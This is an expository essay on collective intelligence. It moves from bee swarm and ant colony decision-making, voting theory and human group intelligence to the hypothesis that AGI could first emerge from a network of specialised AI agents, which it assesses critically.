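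However, real bees seem to work differently from the optimal model, because a stop signal makes a dancer uncommitted instead of converting her to the other site. Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analysed a model with stop signals and found that it balanced speed and accuracy similarly, but not optimally at the settings they tried. Adams and Atterbury point out that colonies, unlike the neural model, come across their options by chance. A scout may discover the best site when the swarm has almost decided on another.

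### What stop signals are for

The model with stop signals also explains something that the drift-diffusion model leaves out, which is how a swarm avoids getting stuck between two equally good sites. Let y₁ and y₂ now be the shares of scouts supporting each site, and u the share that supports neither. If both sites have value v, then:

dy₁/dt = vu + vy₁u − y₁/v − σy₁y₂

Scouts discover and recruit to better sites faster, and abandon them more slowly. The last term is the loss to stop signals, and σ is their strength. Subtracting the matching equation for site 2 gives the growth of site 1's lead:

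dD/dt = (vu − 1/v)D

The stop signals have dropped out, because both sides lose supporters to them at the same rate. They help in a less direct way. By making dancers uncommitted they increase u, which gives both sides more bees to recruit. Once u is greater than 1/v², recruitment outpaces abandonment, so a small lead that arose by chance grows until one site wins. For sites with v above 1, this happens when:

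σ > 4v³ / (v² − 1)²

A swarm choosing between two sites of value 2 stays deadlocked unless σ, the strength of its stop signalling, is above about 3.6. For two sites of value 5, the threshold is only about 0.9. At a strength between these thresholds, a swarm can therefore pick randomly between two excellent sites but stay undecided between two poor ones. In simulations by Pais and colleagues, a swarm stuck between two poor sites chose a better one that its scouts found later. They also suggest that a swarm running out of food could increase its stop signalling until it settles for a poor site. Real swarms can choose one good site over four mediocre ones, which fits the model.

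This sophisticated behaviour comes from simple rules. But Pais and colleagues think the same model may describe regulatory circuits inside a single cell, so sharing equations with a brain is weak evidence that a colony shares the brain's other abilities. The equations describe a choice between existing options, but not how a brain comes up with an option or applies what it learned on one problem to another.

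Insects and neurons also differ more than Hofstadter's comparison suggests. When the University of Bristol announced the 2009 study, it noted that neurons are simple compared with individual insects, which are sophisticated. Part of a swarm's success comes from the abilities of each bee, which can navigate over several kilometres and judge the size of a cavity by walking around inside it.

### Colonies against single ants

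In 2012 Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt compared how well whole colonies and isolated ants chose nests. They used *Temnothorax rugatulus*, an ant whose colonies are small enough to live in a rock crevice. Each colony or lone ant had a choice of either two nests or eight, half of them good and half poor. Lone ants chose well between two nests but much less well among eight. The extra options worsened the colonies' choices much less.

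The difference came from how many nests each ant visited. In a colony, each ant inspected only a few of the eight, and the colony covered the rest by dividing the work. A lone ant had to visit more of them herself, and this seems to have overloaded her. Giving her more time would therefore not obviously help, as it would if the colony were only adding up its members' work. This makes the experiment better evidence of a new group ability than most. (Isolation is an unnatural condition for an ant, though, and it may make her choose worse.)

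In *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) timed decisions by lone ants and by colonies to find out how each evaluates its options. If a decision-maker compares options directly, choosing between two should take longer than accepting one. If it assesses them separately and accepts the first that is good enough, a second option shouldn't slow it down. Lone ants behaved more as if they compared options directly, and colonies more as if they assessed them separately.

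An ant colony may be able to choose a good nest even if each ant follows a very simple rule. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* describes model ants that accept a nest if it is better than a fixed standard and otherwise keep searching. They never compare nests or remember earlier ones, but their collective choices resemble those of real colonies. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* reports a simulation in which a mixture of ants with strict and lenient standards let the colony choose well without any ant comparing nests. A poor nest satisfies only the lenient ants, so it attracts recruiters more slowly than a good one.

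But groups don't always do better. In 2013 Sasaki, Pratt and three colleagues gave colonies and lone ants a choice between two nests, one darker than the other. These ants prefer dark nests. Colonies chose more accurately when the nests were almost equally dark, but lone ants were more accurate when the difference was obvious. Recruitment amplifies small differences, which is useful when each ant's judgement is unreliable, but it can also amplify an early mistake that a lone ant would have corrected by visiting both nests. Honeybees may have a similar problem. *Do small swarms have an advantage when house hunting?* (Schaerf, Makinson and colleagues, 2013) describes a computer model in which larger swarms were sometimes worse at choosing the better of two sites.

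Some behaviour belongs to the group without being a new ability. Neuroscience News' *Ant Colonies Behave Like Neural Networks When Making Decisions* reports an experiment in which Asaf Gal and Daniel Kronauer slowly heated ant nests. Colonies of 36 workers left at about 34°C, but colonies of 200 stayed until it was above 36°C. This temperature depended on the size of the group, so it could not have been a fixed preference of any single ant. Leaving was not a new ability, though, because a lone ant can also walk away from heat.

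### Ants, people and a T-shaped load

In a study published in *PNAS* in December 2024, Tabea Dreyer and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel had ants and people move a large T-shaped object through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The object fits only if the movers turn it correctly, and at one point they have to move it away from the exit before they can get it through. The ants were longhorn crazy ants, which often carry food together and treated the object as food. The researchers made the object and the maze in several sizes so that a single ant could move her load.

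The researchers tested single ants, groups of about seven and groups of about 80. The human versions of the task used one person, groups of six to nine, and groups of 26. Individual people easily beat individual ants, and people did better than ants on average. Larger groups of ants did better than smaller ones, but larger groups of people did not. In some group trials, people could not speak or gesture, and wore masks and sunglasses to hide their faces. Those groups did worse than individual people, and large groups of ants sometimes beat them.

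Dreyer and colleagues attribute the ants' improvement to a collective memory, in which the group keeps its direction even as its members change, without the ants remembering the maze. Each ant tends to pull or lift in line with the load's current movement, and when one lets go, the ant that replaces her feels this movement and joins in. With 80 ants, the direction lasts long enough for the load to slide along a wall after hitting it, and the load eventually reaches the opening. With only a few ants, each one has more influence, and the group loses its direction more easily.

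This is memory, because what happened earlier affects what the group does next, and no ant has to store it. But it holds little more than a direction, and only briefly. The ants can't use it to represent the shape of the maze or plan a turn. It helps with this puzzle because sliding along walls happens to be a good strategy here.

The people failed for a different reason. Each of them could see that the direct route would not work, but without talking, they couldn't easily agree on a clever plan. They tended to pull towards the exit, probably because each person could guess that the others would do so.

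### Stigmergy

A colony can also keep information outside its members. The French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word stigmergy in 1959 for coordination through traces left in the environment. He was studying termites, which build without a plan or a leader because existing work prompts the next step. A termite is more likely to drop its pellet of soil where others have dropped theirs, so a small heap grows into a pillar.

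Ant trails work in a similar way. An ant that has found food leaves a scented chemical, a pheromone, on the way home, and other ants follow it and add more. In a classic experiment, Argentine ants had to cross a bridge with two branches of equal length. Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues found that the ants' choices roughly fitted this formula:

P(A) = (20 + A)² / [(20 + A)² + (20 + B)²]

P(A) is the chance that the next ant takes branch A, and A and B are the numbers of ants that have already taken each branch. If 30 ants have taken A and 10 have taken B, the next ant has a 74% chance of choosing A. If the numbers are 300 and 100, the chance is 88%, although the ratio is the same. The colony soon settles on one branch. When the branches differ in length, it usually settles on the shorter one, because ants that take it get back sooner and reinforce it first, so no ant has to measure either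 branch.

The colony can also get stuck. If researchers open the shorter branch only after the ants have marked the longer one, Argentine ants mostly keep using the longer one. Army ants can fail more seriously because they follow one another's trails almost blindly. A group that loses the main trail may walk in a circle until many of the ants die of exhaustion. In 1921, the naturalist William Beebe described a circle about 370 metres round, which took each ant two and a half hours to complete. The ants were following the rule that normally keeps their column together, and nothing in the colony could detect that the rule had stopped working.

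Unlike an ant's own memory, a trace outlasts the ant that made it, and any number of nestmates can use it without meeting her. AI agents can coordinate in a similar way by editing shared files. But what a trace can store depends on who reads it. An ant reads a trail as a reason to go one way, whereas a person can leave instructions for a task the reader has never seen.

### What general ability would require

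These experiments support the part of Hofstadter's argument that they can test. The way its members interact lets a colony choose better than any one of them could. This is also evidence against the claim that an intelligent thing must be one system. But every success was on a problem the species has faced for millions of years, such as finding a nest or bringing home food.

How carefully a swarm compares nest sites depends on the needs of its species. *Different bees, different needs* (Beekman and Oldroyd, 2018) compares the common honeybee, which nests in tree cavities, with relatives that nest in the open. A cavity-nesting swarm has few suitable sites, and its survival depends on choosing a good one. A dwarf honeybee colony hangs its single comb from a twig, and one twig is often as good as another, so its swarms mainly need to agree on where to fly. Evolution has produced careful comparison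 in the species that needs it, but has given neither bee a general method of choosing that it could use for other decisions.

Slow communication is an obvious explanation for this narrowness. A generous estimate is that a swarm has 500 scouts, each giving a signal every ten seconds, and takes 20 hours of daylight to decide, which comes to 3.6 million signals. By forecasters' estimates of the brain's computation, a human brain passes that many signals through its synapses in less than a millionth of a second. The bees' signals are also simple. J. B. S. Haldane and Helen Spurway estimated in 1954 that a dance conveys about two and a half bits of information about direction, enough to distinguish five or six headings.

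Slowness alone can't be the main obstacle, however, because a swarm running a billion times faster would still only choose nests, even if it did so almost instantly. Slowness does cause practical problems for a colony. Trails evaporate, and workers die after weeks or months, so a long chain of reasoning might lose its early steps before it finished.

A more important difference is that brains change their own connections. Nautilus notes that when two neurons often make each other fire, the synapse between them strengthens. A person can therefore learn to play chess with a brain that evolved for other purposes. Colonies do learn a little. Rock ant colonies get faster at moving when researchers force them to move repeatedly, although the improvement fades if they go too long without moving. But they could already do this task, and nobody has shown a colony learning a new kind of task by reorganising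 how its members interact. A colony would also need signals that its members could combine to describe unfamiliar things, and some way to keep intermediate results until it needed them.

In principle, a group can decide as a unit even if its members are not clever. Bishop and colleagues organised simulated ant-like creatures so that together they could play Hex, a board game that takes planning. Human designers supplied this organisation, which evolution has not given to real ants. Hex also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the result is far from showing that such a group could handle the full range of intellectual tasks.

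A single mind might still do better with the same resources. If one controller received everything the ants observed and had enough computing power, it could do at least as well as the colony, because it could work out what each ant would do and direct the ants accordingly. No ant's brain could do this, so the colony is better than any available individual, but its success doesn't show that dividing intelligence among many bodies is an advantage in itself. The division hinders ants little, because each has little to tell the others. It hindered the silent groups in the maze experiment much more, because their members couldn't share what they knew.

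## Human groups: companies, crowds and juries

Human groups are the only known case of general ability above the level of the individual. Ant and bee colonies outperform their members at a few tasks, but a large company can design a product, defend a patent, negotiate with a government and train new staff, which is more than any one employee could do. On a strict reading of the definition of AGI, no person would qualify, because nobody is a competent surgeon, tax lawyer, composer and structural engineer at once, though a large enough group can include all four.

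But the members of these groups are already generally intelligent. A new employee, unlike an ant, can read an unclear instruction, notice that it went to the wrong department and work out who should have received it. So human groups can show what organisation adds to general intelligence, but not that organisation can produce it from parts that lack it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The simplest gain comes from voting. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote, when one answer is correct. Suppose there are n voters, n is odd, and each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability:

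P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick the k voters who are right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. On average about 61 of the 101 vote correctly, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the majority is wrong only when the number of correct votes is at least two standard deviations below average. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

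The group's gain comes from more than the total work its members do, because it depends on the voters making different mistakes. One voter who considers the question 101 times will mostly repeat her own mistake, so the extra time doesn't give her the same gain.

Shared errors can destroy most of the benefit of majority voting. In a hypothetical court, 101 jurors all hear the same evidence, which is misleading in one trial out of five because an honest witness is mistaken. Each juror is right 70% of the time in ordinary trials and 20% of the time in misleading ones, which still averages 60%. The majority is almost always right in ordinary trials and almost always wrong in misleading ones, so the jury is right 80% of the time. Another thousand jurors wouldn't help, because they would hear the same witness. If everyone votes with the foreman, the jury is right 60% of the time, as often as the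 foreman.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that the theorem's two assumptions, competence and independence, are in basic tension. In the example of the misleading witness, the jurors' errors are independent within each kind of trial, but in misleading trials the jurors are worse than a coin toss. Averaged over all trials, they are better than a coin toss, but their errors are no longer independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the infallibility of huge groups is an artefact of unjustified assumptions, though they accept the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable.

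### Three judges and a contradiction

A group that votes on several connected questions can contradict itself. Christian List and Philip Pettit built their account of group agents around this problem in *Group Agency* (2011). In the standard example, three judges hear a contract dispute. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
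|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority inconsistently holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he isn't liable. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of judgments if it must work for any consistent views the members hold, treat all members alike, and settle every question in the same way from their votes on that question alone.

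A court that wants to avoid contradictions must therefore either vote only on the verdict and give no collective reasons, or vote on the two conditions and derive the verdict from them. In the second case, it finds the defendant liable although two of the three judges disagree. Suppose liability also requires that the breach caused a loss, and each judge rejects a different one of the three conditions. Each condition still gets two votes out of three, so a court that votes on the conditions finds the defendant liable even though every judge disagrees.

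This is why List and Pettit think a group can have views of its own. Knowing each judge's verdict isn't enough to work out the court's. A company that keeps its decisions consistent over the years may likewise hold positions that few of its employees share. List and Pettit don't think this requires anything beyond the members and their procedures. The group's views as a whole still depend on the members' views as a whole, but the two need not match on each question. The argument would apply equally to a network of AI agents, since it is about how judgments combine.

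The example does not show that the group has experiences, or that it is more able than its members. The court could be wrong and all three judges right. But how a group combines its members' opinions can have a large effect on its ability, as Condorcet's figures show. If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time about each of the two original conditions, with all their errors independent, a single judge recognises both conditions only 36% of the time when the defendant is liable. A majority vote on the verdict is then right about 0.2% of the time, but a majority vote on each condition, using the same opinions, gets both right 96% of the time. If one or both conditions are false, each method is right at least 98% of the time.

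### The general factor of group intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor of intelligence. If groups show the same pattern, their ability is general in at least one sense. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) tested for this pattern in 40 groups of three people and then in another 152 groups of two to five. In the first study, the groups thought of uses for a brick, solved visual puzzles, discussed a moral problem, planned a shopping trip and typed a difficult text together.

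A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in the first study and 44% in the second. These numbers sound larger than they are. If k tasks all correlate with each other equally, at r, the main factor accounts for this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Five completely unrelated tasks would therefore still give a share of 20%, and a share of 43% means a correlation of only about 0.29.

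The factor also predicted how well groups did on a task outside the set. It had a correlation of 0.52 with performance at checkers against a computer in the first study, and 0.28 with performance on an architectural design task in the second, so it explained about 27% and 8% of the variation. Members' average intelligence had a correlation of just 0.18 with performance on either task. Groups scored higher on the factor if their members were good at reading emotions and took roughly equal turns to speak. Groups with more women also scored higher, because women did better on the test of reading emotions.

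Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples totalling 487 groups and found that the general factor explained little of the performance on many of the tasks. They also thought the correlations between tasks might be inflated, because a few groups that made little effort would do badly at everything and groups with abler members would do well at everything. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that Credé and Howardson had misread the evidence on the tasks and that the data didn't support effort and ability as the explanation for the correlations.

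*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the largest analysis, supports the collective intelligence factor. It combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. How members worked together predicted a group's score best, followed by members' individual skill and the group's composition. Woolley was one of the researchers, which matters because independent attempts to reproduce her results have gone badly.

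*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) counted 19 samples, seven collected independently of Woolley and her co-authors. Woolley's group found the collective intelligence factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt failed partly or completely. Across eight samples with 857 groups, the factor correlated on average 0.26 with performance on other tasks. Members' average intelligence correlated only 0.06, but that figure comes from 366 groups and its margin of error runs from −0.08 to 0.20. Three earlier meta-analyses had put the correlation between members' average intelligence and group performance at 0.28, about the same as for the collective factor. Rowe and colleagues therefore advise organisations to keep using individual tests for now.

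The type of task may explain some of the conflict. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison by Graf-Drasch and colleagues that found a single factor only for tasks with a clear method and one correct answer. It also points out that the usual test of reading emotions partly measures vocabulary, so it may partly measure ordinary intelligence. Woolley and colleagues have themselves moved to a more complicated model. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) found that a hierarchy with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning fitted the data best, especially in groups that had worked together for some time.

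Even a well-replicated factor would not show whether groups can do things their members can't, because it describes how groups differ from one another. It could appear in a sample where every group did worse than its best member would have done alone, as long as some groups were consistently better than others.

### Bostrom's three forms and the company

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could greatly exceed human intelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it would finish four years of doctoral research in three and a half hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter,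 roughly as people are smarter than other animals. Adding more chimpanzees to a group doesn't enable it to prove theorems, and Bostrom thought there could be a similar gap between people and a quality superintelligence.

Some people say that companies are already superintelligent. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* sets out their argument that companies can think about the world in general, outperform individuals at a wide range of tasks, and pursue goals, such as profit, that differ from humanity's. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* accepts this only in a limited sense. Companies come closest to collective superintelligence, but Bostrom reserved that term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any current human group.

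One objection is that organisations are less versatile than people. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* attributes this objection to Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on the risks of AI. The objection is weak because a company can give an employee an unfamiliar problem, and so has at least some of that person's versatility.

Yudkowsky has a better objection, which appears in *Corporations vs. superintelligences* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which he contributed heavily. Companies far outperform individuals only at tasks that many people can work on in parallel. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have done little better than let its strongest player play, and the world champion would still have won. Companies also don't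 think faster than their employees, because adding people doesn't shorten a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

According to Arbital, corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and companies are often worse strategists than their smartest employee. An internal prediction market might help. Employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time, and the price combines what they know. Very few companies have one, perhaps because the predictions embarrass overconfident managers.

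By the strict test of giving the best member as much time as the whole group, even Boeing may only be adding up its engineers' work. If 10,000 engineers spend five years on an airliner, that is 50,000 years of work, or more than a thousand careers. Someone who lived that long could learn each speciality in turn and might finish the design alone. Boeing's success therefore gives little reason to expect a company to solve a problem that is too hard for all of its members. (Economists have also estimated how much of the extra effort large teams waste.)

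### Kasparov against the World

Arbital uses a 1999 chess game as its real example of a task that divides badly. Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated player in the world, played White over the internet against anyone who wanted to join the other side. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They chose each move by vote and had about a day and a half to do so. Four young players, whom the organisers had recruited, recommended moves. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

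The result fits the objection, but the game was close. Kasparov said he had put more effort into it than into any other game. Databases that list the correct result for every position with few pieces later showed that, with correct play, the game would still have been a draw after the World's 50th move. In 1996 his rival Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters, so the organisers of the 1999 game added the advisers and a discussion forum to avoid another easy win.

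Much of the World's strength came from one of those advisers, Irina Krush, who was 15. She kept a tree of possible continuations and updated it with suggestions and refutations posted on the forum, so contributors could examine different lines without repeating one another's work. Players much stronger than Krush began sending her their ideas. On the tenth move she found a continuation that had never appeared in a recorded game, and it gave the World a promising position. A group can divide chess analysis fairly well once somebody has organised it. Because a group's ability to share a task depends partly on whether anyone has found a way to divide it, it is risky to declare in advance that a group can't.

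The voters followed Krush's recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Twice the other three advisers all preferred a different move, and both times her choice was good. On the 54th move she and others on the forum recommended giving up a pawn. The other three advisers suggested moves that would have kept the draw, but the voters sided with Krush again, and Kasparov then had a forced win. Having thousands of voters did little to prevent her mistake from deciding the move because so many relied on the same analysis, like the jurors who all heard the same witness.

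One game isn't enough to show how much a crowd adds. The World had help from grandmasters and chess computers, while Kasparov sometimes consulted two other players and read the World's forum during the game. Nobody had the World's strongest contributor play him alone under the same conditions, so there is no way to tell whether the group played better than its best member would have. The group did not play better than the best individual in the world, which a collective superintelligence at chess would have to do.

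A commenter on AISafety.info's article argued that clever enough organisation could overcome this limit, because many ordinary minds could together emulate a greater one. This is right in principle, since people with pencils can carry out any computation, including that of a program that beats every human player. But they would be very slow. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations to produce one token. A million clerks who each did one operation every ten seconds, and never waited for one another, would take about three months to produce that token. Their general intelligence would also be wasted, because even a clerk who understood the question would still have to do the next sum on the list.

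## The proposal that AGI will first appear as a network of agents

Some researchers expect AGI to appear first in a network of AI agents that, unlike a company's employees, are not generally intelligent themselves. The idea is older than these agents, which are AI models set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results.

### From Minsky to Drexler

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the mind as a large collection of small, mindless processes. He called these processes agents too, though they are far simpler than today's AI agents. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder switches on other agents that choose a spot, add blocks and decide when the tower is high enough. The agent that adds blocks relies on others that find a block, pick it up and put it in place. Minsky thought intelligence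 came from the variety of such agents, not from any single principle. But his theory describes processes inside one person's head, so it gives little reason to think that separate machines would together form a mind.

In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (1988), Daniel Hillis, a student of Minsky's who built computers with thousands of processors, warned that emergence is useless as a plan for building a thinking machine. Water molecules follow simple rules and form snowflakes and whirlpools. If randomly connected neurons produced intelligence in the same way, an engineer could build a thinking machine by connecting enough artificial ones, without understanding intelligence. Hillis objected that calling intelligence emergent doesn't explain how to build the machine or why it would work. Language models partly support his view. Nobody designed their abilities in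 detail, but a large network of artificial neurons can do nothing useful until training adjusts its weights. Anyone who expects AGI to emerge from a network of agents should therefore be able to explain what would organise them.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge suggested that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. He didn't explain how this would happen. Including the users also makes it hard to tell how much of the intelligence would be artificial.

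*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a more definite mechanism, called comprehensive AI services. LessWrong defines a service, as Drexler uses the term, as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a document would be an example. To create a service, researchers choose a problem, specify what counts as a good solution and run a program to find a system that produces one. Drexler's slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) treat this research as a set of tasks that AI could also take over. AI could then develop a new service whenever somebody needed one, and the services together would be general even though each was narrow. Open-ended agents would be optional, and a passage quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* describes them as just one class of product.

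A sceptic could object that Drexler's proposal still depends on an AGI, because a system that can create a good specialist for any task would itself be one. Drexler answers that many narrow services could share the work of creating specialists too. Nobody has shown that all of this work can be divided that way, especially deciding which problems are worth solving.

### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the current version of the idea, the patchwork AGI hypothesis, in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They defined AGI as a system that can perform any task people can routinely perform, and they thought no single model came close. Models could reason at PhD level on some hard problems but made embarrassing mistakes on easy ones, and most could not complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than three hours. But different agents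 had different strengths, which a network might combine.

Agents combine their skills mainly by delegating tasks. An agent that receives a task passes it to whichever agent has the most skill or the right tools. If no agent is good enough, the network can split the task, restate it or have several agents work on it together. Agents differ partly because of their scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools and controls the order of its steps. Scaffolding for one field often makes an agent better in that field and worse in others, so even agents that use similar models can become specialists.

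Delegation also requires agents to find and understand one another. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (2024) is a standard for connecting models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (2025) lets agents from different companies exchange tasks. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. Agents that can write to one another and share files can already describe unfamiliar tasks and store intermediate results, neither of which ant colonies can do.

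The change from network to AGI could be gradual, as agents gain skills, or sudden. If the necessary skills already exist but are scattered across agents, a better orchestrator, the program or agent that assigns the work, could make the network much more capable almost at once. The change could also happen without an orchestrator, if agents find one another in public directories or buy one another's services. The proposal partly answers Hillis by identifying protocols, orchestrators and payments as ways to organise the agents, but it doesn't show that these would organise them well enough.

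### Cheap specialists and transaction costs

Tomašev and colleagues expect AGI to appear first as many agents rather than one giant model, mainly for economic reasons. A business with thousands of invoices to read has little reason to pay for the most capable model if a cheap one is good enough. Such demand supports a large market of specialised agents, along with software that chooses between them. Tomašev and colleagues describe AGI as a "state of affairs" in this market, with people mostly directing and checking the work.

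Whether the market grows depends on transaction costs, which include the cost of finding an agent, connecting to it and checking its results. Suppose a task costs $1.00 with a general model and 60 cents with a specialist. If transaction costs are 5 cents, using the specialist saves 35 cents. If they are 50 cents, the general model is cheaper and the network stays sparse. Tomašev and colleagues think standard protocols could bring these costs close to zero, in which case the network might grow faster than the safety measures for it. But they also note that businesses took a long time to benefit from electricity and computers because they had to reorganise first.

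Falling prices could erase the network's cost advantage. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark has fallen roughly 5- to 13-fold a year since 2023. If both prices in the example fell tenfold, the specialist would be only 4 cents cheaper, and a 5-cent transaction cost would exceed the saving. The network would keep its advantage only if transaction costs fell about as fast, or if people moved on to larger and more expensive tasks.

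A bigger problem is that if the general model can do everything the specialists can, the network saves money but adds no new abilities. For a network to become an AGI before any single model does, some of its members must be able to do tasks that the best general model can't do at any price.

### The financial report

The main example in *Distributional AGI Safety* is a financial report produced by four agents. Agent A coordinates the work and asks agent B, which has a search tool, to find market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the group can do financial analysis although no single agent in it can.

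This conclusion depends on which agent has which tools. Agent A can't search or run code, but nothing in the example suggests it would do either badly if it had the software. A fair comparison between a group and its best member would give that member the group's tools and total working time. A single agent with a search tool, a document reader and a way to run code could go through the same steps in order, and commercial assistants already combine these tools. The example describes a sensible division of work, but not an ability that only a group can have.

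A larger report would change little. If it covered 500 companies and each filing ran to 100,000 tokens, the filings would total 50 million tokens, more than a typical model can hold in its context. Five hundred agents could read one filing each. But one agent could also read the filings one at a time, writing down the figures and clearing its context after each, so the group would mostly save time.

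The group has a firmer advantage if its members can't share their access. Suppose each of three banks lets only its own agent examine its customers' accounts. Tracing a fraud across all three banks would then require all three agents, however capable any one of them was. The group would have a real ability, but it would come from the banks' permissions rather than the agents' intelligence.

Giving one agent every tool is also a less clear test when the tools are themselves AI systems. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which general language models do poorly without help. A language model that uses AlphaFold could count as one agent with a tool or as a network of two systems. If "every tool" includes every specialist model, then the single agent and the network are the same system. The patchwork hypothesis therefore makes a distinct prediction only if several agents also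 share the planning and judging. If one agent does all the planning and judging and only calls narrow programs, the result is closer to a single AGI with good software.

### Recognising a patchwork AGI

A company can test a single new model before release and announce what it can do, but a patchwork AGI might never have such a release, because its parts could come from many companies and nobody may have intended to build it. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its agents can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Monitors could track the hardest tasks that the best teams of agents complete and how often new collaborations lead to new abilities. They could also map which agents communicate and watch for a stable, busy cluster, which Tomašev and colleagues call an "intelligence core".

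Monitors who looked only for these signs would miss the simplest kind of patchwork. Suppose humans can do a thousand tasks, and ten agents can each do a different hundred. With good routing, the network can do all thousand and is an AGI by Tomašev and colleagues' definition, even though each task can be done by a single agent. Since they expect much of the work to consist of sending each task to the most skilled agent, monitors would also have to measure the range of tasks the whole network can do.

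Communication patterns are weaker evidence. A stable, busy cluster of agents might just be running a company's payroll. Finding one would be a reason to test those agents together, but it wouldn't show how capable they are.

### Agent collectives after AGI

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom also work at Google DeepMind, discuss groups of AGI agents as a route from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). They use "AGI" for a system roughly as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks, a lower bar than doing the full range of tasks people can do. An ASI would far surpass AGI. As a rough standard, it would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The other three routes they describe are larger models with more data and computation, new kinds of algorithm, and AI that improves AI.

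The two papers share an author, Matija Franklin, and don't contradict each other, since networks could matter at both stages. But human groups are much better evidence for the later stage, because their members are already generally intelligent, like the agents in Genewein's collectives. Richard Ngo's 2020 post *AGIs as collectives* also starts with members that are already AGIs. He expects a cooperating group of them to exceed any single member, and thinks it might be useful to treat the group as a single AGI.

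Genewein and colleagues also expect AI organisations to need fewer layers of management, because an AGI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. But reading takes capacity. If 10,000 agents each sent a 1,000-token report, the executive would have to process 10 million tokens before deciding anything. It could have other agents summarise the reports, but that would add back a layer of management.

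### A formal case for agents

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the ICML machine learning conference, try to show mathematically that systems of specialised agents learn better than one large model. Part of their argument is that a single model has to compromise. It uses the same weights for every task, and the best weights for one task may be wrong for another. For a model with just one weight, θ, the cost of compromise is approximately:

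penalty = Σ (α_k / 2) · h_k · (θ − θ_k)²

Here α_k is how common task k is, θ_k is the best weight for it, and h_k is how quickly performance gets worse as the weight moves away from θ_k. If two equally common tasks have best weights of 0 and 2, and h is 1 for both, the best compromise is θ = 1 and the penalty is 0.5. Two specialists could each use their own best weight and avoid the penalty. Liao and colleagues call this the Average Trap and expect it to get worse as a model takes on more varied tasks.

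But a slightly larger model could avoid the penalty entirely by having a second weight that adds 2 only when the input belongs to the second task. Liao and colleagues themselves assume that different tasks have distinct kinds of input and, in the next step of their argument, that the model is large enough to fit all its training data. Under those assumptions, one model can learn to behave differently on each task. Liao and colleagues answer that training on one task can still push the weights in a direction that harms another. This can slow training, but it doesn't prove that the finished model must be a compromise.

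Their most striking result is about data. Suppose inputs can vary in D independent ways overall, but in only d ways within any one task. With N training examples and K specialists, they estimate the errors as:

single model: error ≈ N^(−1/D)

specialists: error ≈ K · N^(−1/d)

If D is 20, d is 5 and K is 10, reducing the error to 0.1 takes 10²⁰ examples for the single model and 10¹⁰ for the specialists, which is ten billion times fewer.

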